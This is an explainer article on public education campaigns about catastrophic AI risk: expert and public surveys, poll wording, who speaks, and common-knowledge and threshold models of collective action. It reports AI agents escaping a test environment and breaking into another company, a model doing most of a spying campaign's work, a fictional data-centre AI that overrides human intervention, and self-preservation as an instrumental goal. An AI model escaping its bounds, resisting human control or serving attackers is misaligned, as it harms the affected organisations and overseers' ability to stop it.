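# Public education campaigns about catastrophic AI risk

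## What is a public education campaign about catastrophic AI risk?

A public education campaign is an organised effort to accurately inform a whole population about a risk and what people can do about it. Governments have run such campaigns about smoking, HIV and drink-driving. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence contributes to mass death, the collapse of vital systems such as power or banking, or the permanent loss of human control. Human extinction is the extreme case.

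Catastrophic AI risk reached a mass audience in the second half of 2026. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes a surge of attention in September to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and to company heads who called for slower development. Six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on September 29. In one September poll, most Americans saw some risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). It is less clear where this interest will lead. Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the new year, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.

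### The risk and its three main routes

The number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe varies widely between sources. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples. Computer scientist Stephen Casper said in the Harvard Gazette article *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he and his co-authors studied terrorist attacks with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, because some laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) use similar thresholds. The higher death toll is tens of thousands of times the lower one, so audiences can't tell what scale of harm a campaign means by "catastrophic" unless it gives a number.

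Deliberate misuse is the easiest route to picture. Someone with basic scientific training asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, and the chatbot supplies what they lacked. Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its Claude model in May 2025 because it could no longer rule this out. The BL:UF's *AᵢPOCALYPSE NOW?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not shown that the model could do it. Misuse also includes cyberattacks. The same article describes a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations in which Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-linked group. In LBC's *Anthropic whistleblower warns AI disaster could happen 'before close of decade'*, Coxon said a disaster within three years would most likely involve a biological weapon or a new virus. Casper expects most of the danger to come from poorly guarded commercial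 models and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are hard to safeguard.

Loss of control means, roughly, that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. This definition is rough because *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus that a policymaker could use. In a small and recoverable example in July 2026, agents from OpenAI (programs that work on a task for long periods without supervision) left a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. A catastrophic loss of control would require AI systems with far more power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, that nobody could recover from such an incident once capable systems had enough control over data centres,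 factories and weapons. Many warnings concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The fear is that AI capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could make them safe. People could also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another.

The third route is the failure of vital systems, which can happen without a terrorist or a rebellious machine. Head Topics' *Experts Warn AI Apocalypse Risk Is Exceptionally High Within Three Years* describes a fictional AI system that runs a large data centre and has been told to protect the data and keep services running. When a software fault spreads, cutting off the affected networks would protect the data but interrupt banking, government services and power supplies. The system leaves the networks on while it writes a repair, and it treats human intervention as a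 delay. Ordinary faults already cause some of this damage. In October 2025 an error at Amazon Web Services, which was not caused by AI, took Snapchat, Reddit and the British banks Lloyds and Halifax offline for 15 hours. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies accident analysis to cases in which AI is one component of a larger control system.

These routes overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly divides the causes into misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong goals) and systemic risk, and notes that misuse can produce misalignment if someone corrupts a model's training. Finer divisions also exist. In a survey in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts answered questions about 24 separate risks. A campaign still has reason to separate the routes, because a listener who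 finds machine takeover absurd may find a home-made pathogen believable.

### Education, advocacy, alerts and skills training

The purpose of education is to increase people's knowledge. A clear example is a free online introduction to AI safety described in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit. The course has worked if a student understands the risk better, even if the student then opposes every law that CAIS would like.

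Advocacy aims at support for a policy, so by that measure the same student counts as a failure. CAIS also backs Team Human, a movement of video makers whose petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, asks for a global slowdown through international agreements. CAIS will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. One organisation can honestly do both education and advocacy, but it helps the audience to know which one they are seeing. A single advertisement often does both. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence (AI far smarter than all humans) would go catastrophically wrong if companies built it with current methods, launched a campaign so that people could see what they were "being signed up for, and say no". In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's film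 neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten anyone. If that is right, the film asks viewers for a decision without giving them the knowledge to make it.

Unlike a public education campaign, an emergency alert tells people in a particular area about an imminent danger, such as a flood, and what to do in the next minutes or hours. As of 2026, most warnings about AI concern a span of years and no particular place, so they cannot be issued as alerts. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could justify an alert, and people would presumably respond better if they already understood how such an attack might happen.

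AI skills training teaches people how to instruct a chatbot, check its answers, and recognize where it might save them time at work. A course can teach all of this without mentioning the risk of losing control of AI. A government that promises to "educate the public about AI" may mean only this kind of training.

### Who could speak to the public

Researchers can explain how the systems work and why control might fail. They disagree with one another, although Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Their vocabulary can also mislead the public. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher may say "10%" to mean enormous uncertainty, while a lay person hears a level of risk that nobody would accept from an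 aircraft.

Company staff have information that outsiders lack. According to 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an article from a non-profit that gives careers advice, the leading companies already use models internally that surpass anything available to the public. Many employees also hold shares, whose value may fall if regulators slow the company and may rise if investors conclude that its product is extraordinarily powerful. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares would have vested and so had nothing to gain by inflating Anthropic's value. That answers the charge of self-interest, but critics in Fortune (2026) also complained that he named no specific wrongdoing. He addressed his main request to fellow researchers, so his warning frightened other people without telling them what to do.

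A third-party evaluator is a body outside an AI company that tests its models or examines its safety claims. The most important one here is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and investigates incidents. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's president describes it as accountable to the public, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. But METR sees only what companies agree to show it, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted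 the most important evidence from a METR report in November. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also says that it struggles to keep up with the models, and she rejects the comforting idea that experts must have the situation under control, in a statement reproduced in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* (2026).

Governments can reach everybody, and some have private access to the technology. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) explains that US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release under a voluntary arrangement. Governments also have their own interests. President Trump stresses the race with China and has called claims about AI risk a "hoax", although he later published the accord with the companies. Officials who worry about the risk may be unable to say so. Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026) recounts that Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse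 spent a year as a communications officer at the UK's AI Security Institute, then left to speak her mind.

Campaign groups know how to turn a technical argument into a request, and they have a policy to promote. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* opens with the risk of extinction and asks for a ban on developing superintelligence. They increasingly work through video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on covering rogue AI. Video makers understand their audiences and have their trust (Team Human's creators claim more than 300 million subscribers). But few can check the evidence themselves, and the people who recruit them want a particular message conveyed.

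Journalists can check all these speakers' claims against one another, but they also compete for attention. The Head Topics article says experts consider an AI takeover or catastrophic failure "imminent", while Mother Jones, covering much the same warnings, reports that even the most worried community mostly expects the extreme risks to arise in a few years and does not consider them inevitable. Publishers may also have a stake. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the Mother Jones article discloses.

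### Whether to campaign, and how

Some advocates want to tell the public everything, frankly. 80,000 Hours argues that large majorities of Americans, Europeans and Australians already consider the pace of AI dangerous, but that the issue lacks salience, meaning importance to people compared with other issues. It argues that people judge which worries are reasonable by listening to those they trust, so anyone who fears extinction should say so. It expects politicians to act then, because they dread being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence signed by many experts, was similarly meant to make the most severe concerns easier to voice.

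*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction narratives have not produced sustained mobilisation, and it offers three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death. They underestimate compounding growth, so a technology that doubles in ability every few months does not alarm them until late. They also find nothing from their own lives in a story about the end of humanity. The paper recommends emphasising nearer harms, and the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the same title mentions job loss. Someone can accept this argument without doubting the catastrophic risk. The weakness of the approach is that concern about nearer harms may not transfer to catastrophic ones, since a person who fears for her job may demand retraining and remain indifferent to pathogens.

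An alternative is to skip the public and inform decision-makers. The BL:UF observes that the power to slow AI down lies with the companies, Congress and investors. Briefing a few hundred people well might therefore achieve more than making a hundred million anxious. MIRI's staff describe some misconceptions that briefings could correct. In *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, they recall policymakers in Washington who thought that the companies had their systems under control, and people in the industry who thought that regulation would solve the problem. Wilson, in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that governments follow public concern and that policy papers alone will not move them. The two sides disagree about whether officials fail to act because they do not know about the risk or because nobody will punish them for inaction.

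Sceptics oppose a campaign because they consider its extreme claims unsound. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, since AI will mediate all the information people receive. Other sceptics in the same article argue that talk of doom distracts from present harms and could produce rules that favour the largest companies. The critics in Mother Jones dispute the forecasts. They argue that recent progress has depended on huge investments of money and computing power, which may not continue; that simulated tests may be a poor guide to real work; and that AI that helps with AI research would not necessarily set off runaway growth. These are serious objections to a confident prediction of superintelligence by a given year, but they are much weaker against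 a warning about misuse, which does not require runaway growth.

### What success would mean

A successful campaign would leave people with accurate beliefs, and alarm is a poor measure of that. Someone who comes away certain that AI will kill everyone next year believes something the evidence does not support. The relevant standard is calibration, which means, for example, that about one in ten of the events a speaker calls 10% likely should happen. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way, but one can score the same speaker's forecasts about next year's AI models.

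People also need to know what others believe. A worried majority can stay quiet because of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but wrongly think few others do. Roughly the opposite is common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A broadcast that everyone knows everyone else watched may create common knowledge, while a leaflet that each household reads alone may not, even if it informs everyone.

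Finally, a campaign has to give people something to do. An actionable warning tells its audience what may happen, to whom, when, and what they can do. It works through efficacy, a person's belief that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out. "Leave the valley by six o'clock" easily meets this standard. For AI, the obvious actions are political. 80,000 Hours suggests writing a personal letter to an elected representative or visiting them, and cites surveys in which over 90% of US congressional staff thought such contact would help to sway an undecided member. Recommending political action moves a campaign from education towards advocacy. A campaign could limit this by showing people how to reach their representative and letting them decide what to ask for.

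## How do researchers and the public differ in what they believe about AI risk?

Most Americans and about half of AI researchers see a real chance that AI will lead to disaster. The two groups differ more about how useful AI will be, how quickly it will improve and whether anyone should slow it down. Exact comparisons are difficult because researchers usually give probabilities, while pollsters offer the public words such as "moderate" or "concerned".

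### What AI researchers estimate

The best-known expert figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to *FAQ*, a reply to critics by AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey. The organisers collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. They emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. About one in ten replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

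These researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, higher than the median because some researchers gave much larger numbers. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

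"Disempowerment" covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. AI Impacts concedes that it cannot tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, though it has some evidence that the share is low. A campaign that tells the public "researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" therefore misreports the survey.

Researchers also expect powerful AI sooner than they used to. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By 2023 the date was 2047, and in the latest survey it was 2042. They disagree about how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster progress, 34% slower progress and 29% the current speed. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

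All these answers predate the incidents and resignations of 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a newer survey of 103 AI researchers, which the publication Cybernews conducted in early October. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Almost four in ten wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. If Sandle was describing the same survey, as seems likely, his figure of "more than half" also includes researchers who want to stop development altogether. With 103 respondents, a result near 40% could be wrong by ten points either way even if Cybernews had picked them at random.

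### Who answers, and how wording moves the median

Researchers who worry about AI risk may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this in 2023 by describing its survey only as being about "the future of AI progress", paying respondents and sending many reminders. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that safety campaigners did not produce the 2023 result. The response rate fell from 15% in that survey to 10% in the newer one, so the same checks are less reassuring about the newer median of 10%.

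Other biases probably remain. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate in 2023 and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The latest sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the organisers took names.

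Some of those staff give far higher estimates in public. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at roughly one half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the non-profit that filmed the interviews, found the interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

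Before a public event at Harvard University, audience members answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their median answer fell in the 40–60% band. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports the Harvard survey, attributes the difference mainly to who chose to attend, the change in wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

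Wording alone can change survey answers substantially. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2042. Others were asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and their 50% date was 2098, 56 years later, though the two events sound almost identical. AI Impacts also discusses a study in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers given as percentages. AI Impacts replies that this result has been found only once, and that a researcher who means a tiny fraction of a percent would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but it does not show which format gives better answers.

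Some critics reject surveys that ask researchers for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their view that the question's framing exaggerates the danger. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that asking for a probability treats researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future. In summer 2024 they instead asked AI researchers around the world an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and another 4% named the closely related worry of alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%) were all more common.

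This result does not contradict the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist. The newer survey is also not clearly more representative. O'Donovan's team emailed 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 4,260 appear in the analysis. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while AI Impacts, in criticising the survey, gives 4%, which counts only those in the analysis.

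AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' forecasts are unreliable. It defends publishing them because many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey shows otherwise. The survey is safest to cite in public as strong evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, because it is only weak evidence about how large the risk is.

### What experts mean by a catastrophe

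*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. In late 2025, the experts considered a future in which governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. In a scenario with practical safeguards, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance.

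The threshold for "catastrophic" explains much of this. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. An expert could therefore expect a "catastrophe" from AI in which nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and that the percentages summarise what experts believe rather than how often such events occur. The risks also overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. For comparison, the researchers cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

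### Why experts disagree with one another

Researchers' estimates of AI risk depend partly on what they think an AI system is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) The respondents' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

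Many of these experts did not know the main arguments of AI safety. For example, "instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. 63% of the experts had never heard of the term or had heard of it but knew nothing more, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Experts familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely than the others to agree that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI (15% compared with 41%).

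Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. He cannot tell from his data whether this is true, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme where he did the study. He also gave participants one of four short texts to read and found no clear change in their beliefs. Only 87 people continued past that stage, or about 22 for each text, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason for public campaigns not to assume that a good article will change many minds.

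### What Americans told pollsters

Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, a total of 63%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The Express Tribune introduced the poll by saying that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", although only 26% chose that answer.

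Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In October 2025, a YouGov poll for Yahoo News had already found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

| What respondents said | Share of US adults | Date |
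|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | September 2026 |
| The risk of this is significant or almost certain | 37% | September 2026 |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | October 2025 |
| The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% | September 2026 |
| They are concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% | September 2026 |

The word "concerned" probably draws the most agreement because it requires no estimate of probability, and someone who thinks the chance is 1% can still be very concerned. "Moderate" is also vague, since a researcher who believes the risk is 10% might reasonably call it moderate or significant. The polls therefore cannot establish whether the public is more or less pessimistic than researchers. The table also can't be used to measure change between 2025 and 2026, because the questions differ.

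Poll wording may affect how partisan AI risk looks. In the Politico poll, 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of each group thought it almost certain. The parties look further apart in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports on a poll for The Economist in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". That phrase may bring to mind jobs, the environment or regulation, on which the parties already disagree. An Associated Press poll, also reported by Common Dreams, found that about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

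The choice of answers matters just as much when polls ask about the pace of AI development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know, which leaves no room for a middle option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, found that Americans preferred to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A campaigner who cites the 48% as public support for a halt should explain that many of those people might choose a slowdown if a poll offered it.

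Americans are more willing to believe AI company leaders' warnings than to trust the companies to handle the danger. About half of respondents to the Politico poll thought AI executives believed their own warnings about human extinction, while 26% considered the warnings a marketing tactic, according to Cumhuriyet's Turkish-language report *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Respondents to the CBS News poll tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own and wanted government involved too. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

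### Where the gap lies

Researchers and the public differ most clearly on the benefits of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with the British public, using a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, but 36% of the public did. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later. There is a similar gap in the United States. Portfolio reports that in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the general public.

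The public also expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts and ordinary people the same forecasting questions. Portfolio notes that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of these forecasts. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Many people may therefore fear AI while underestimating how soon it will affect them.

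This method could also be used to compare beliefs about catastrophe fairly. The institute has already asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The institute later checks how accurate each group's forecasts were, which is impossible with a question about whether someone is "concerned".

News reports can blur timing further. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next ten years. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the body, but its summary says "this decade", which had little more than three years left in September 2026. Someone who read only the summary would think the danger was much closer than Hubinger claimed.

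Researchers and the public have similar views about the source of the danger. Americans in the CBS News poll worried more that people would use AI to hurt others than that AI would act on its own, although most worried about both. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about 70% of researchers saw cause for substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups obtain tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The British public and the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three harms. A campaign about loss of control would need to explain more than one about misuse, which both groups already fear.

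According to the Los Angeles Times, a machine could escape human control by taking dangerous or illegal steps towards a goal that people set, even if it neither hated people nor was conscious. But a survey respondent who ticks "significant risk" may be thinking of a film, a pathogen, or nothing specific, and the results would not show which.

Researchers doubt that the public understands AI. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5% named public misunderstanding of AI as their greatest worry, more than named existential risk. This result reflects researchers' opinions and doesn't measure what the public knows. Experience with chatbots may not help much. In the 2025 Yahoo poll described by SmarterArticles, 85% of people who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful, but a person can get a good recipe from one without learning that AI agents can work unsupervised for hours.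 Pollsters could measure public understanding directly by asking people to tell real incidents from invented ones, or to say what an AI agent can do that a chatbot can't. Campaigners who asked these questions before and after a campaign began would learn whether it had taught people anything, even if their level of concern stayed the same.

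## How does shared knowledge of a risk lead to collective action?

People often don't act on a danger until they expect others to act too. If one engineer quits an AI company in protest, she loses her salary and the company can replace her, but it probably can't replace hundreds who quit together. Each engineer's decision therefore depends on what she thinks the others believe and will do. A voter deciding whether to raise AI with a candidate makes a similar judgment, with less at stake. This is one reason Congress still seemed unlikely in September 2026 to pass a law about AI that year, even though most Americans saw at least a moderate risk from it.

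### Why private belief is not enough

Philosophers distinguish between mutual knowledge and common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, but each student may think that she alone knows. If one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

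Such an announcement can change what people do. Suppose several people have eaten spare ribs and two of them have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy person has wiped her face. Both messy diners already knew that someone was messy, because each could see the other. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. Since the other diner didn't, both conclude that they are messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. With three messy diners it takes three rings, and so on. Without the announcement, nobody could have reasoned this way.

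The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, in a book about social conventions. He and the economist Thomas Schelling were interested in problems where people want to make matching choices. For example, a man and woman who lose each other in a department store will meet only if both go to the same floor. It makes sense for him to go to the second floor if he expects her to go there, but whether she goes depends on whether she expects him to, and so on. If it is common knowledge that both will go to the second floor, neither has a reason to hesitate.

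The political scientist Michael Chwe applied this idea to public events in his 2001 book *Rational Ritual*. He argued that ceremonies and popular broadcasts are powerful partly because each audience member knows that others are watching. One of his examples is advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. Companies have used it to launch products, such as a new type of computer, that people want more if they expect others to buy them.

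People's willingness to act on a risk depends partly on whether they expect others to act too. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to sign a public call for slower AI development. If enough colleagues sign, she values the result at 4 points. If too few do, she damages her career and loses 6 points. If she stays silent, she gains and loses nothing. Signing is worthwhile if 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 0, where *p* is the probability that enough colleagues will sign, so *p* must be above 60%. She could be convinced of the danger and still stay silent because she thinks *p* is 30%. Another private briefing about the danger would not help, but an open meeting at which her colleagues admitted to the same fears might, because it could raise her estimate of *p*.

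The psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested this mechanism in experiments published in 2014. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. In some versions, a messenger told participants about the larger profit. In others, both partners heard about it over a loudspeaker. More participants tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement, even compared with messenger versions in which both partners had the information. The experiments are better evidence that people notice common knowledge than that a campaign could use it to change policy, because the stakes were far lower than a career or an election.

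### How one person's reluctance can stop a hundred others

Groups can also differ in how much encouragement their members need to act. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the person begins to think the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks. His main example is a riot, but he also intended the model to cover strikes, voting and the spread of new products.

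Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters, so nobody joins in. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

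The general rule is *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have acted by time *t* and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. If 60% have acted so far, the share who will have acted by the next period is the share with thresholds of 60% or less. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already acted.

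Strong feelings therefore don't guarantee action. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1, meaning that each person will act once one other person has. They are all eager to act, but none of them ever does because nobody will go first. Everyone in Granovetter's first crowd acts, even though its members are much less eager on average.

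Macy and Evtushenko also found that real groups may be less fragile than Granovetter's example suggests. People in his example follow their thresholds exactly, but in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations they occasionally join too early or hold back for no particular reason. At one setting, people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. This was enough to remove most of the unpredictability, and it could even start a movement that had no natural instigator. Both papers describe imaginary crowds, so they don't show what thresholds AI researchers or voters have. But they suggest that a campaign that knows people's average level of concern still knows little about whether they will act.

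### When people misjudge what others think

Thresholds for joining in are based on how many people seem to be acting or willing to act, and people can misjudge that number. Climate change is a clear case of this pluralistic ignorance. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber surveyed a representative sample of 6,119 Americans for a study published in 2022. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, depending on the policy, but on average respondents thought that only 37% to 43% of Americans did.

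Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk found a similar error worldwide in a 2024 study of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of those surveyed, 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but on average they estimated that 43% of other people would. Some of the 69% might not actually give the money, so the gap between what people would do and what others expect of them may be smaller than 26 percentage points.

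Americans may misjudge one another's views on AI in the same way, but the Politico, CBS News and Quinnipiac polls can't show this because they record only people's own opinions. An 80,000 Hours article claims that someone is funding large numbers of fake accounts on X to create the impression that most people oppose AI regulation. The article doesn't say who is responsible, and its evidence is that the author sees such posts every day. If the claim is true, journalists and politicians who spend a lot of time on X may misjudge public opinion more than those who read polls.

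Pollsters could test for pluralistic ignorance cheaply by asking people whether AI development should slow down and what percentage of Americans they think would say yes. If the guesses were far too low, a campaign could help just by publishing the real figure. If the guesses were accurate, there would have to be another reason people don't talk about AI.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

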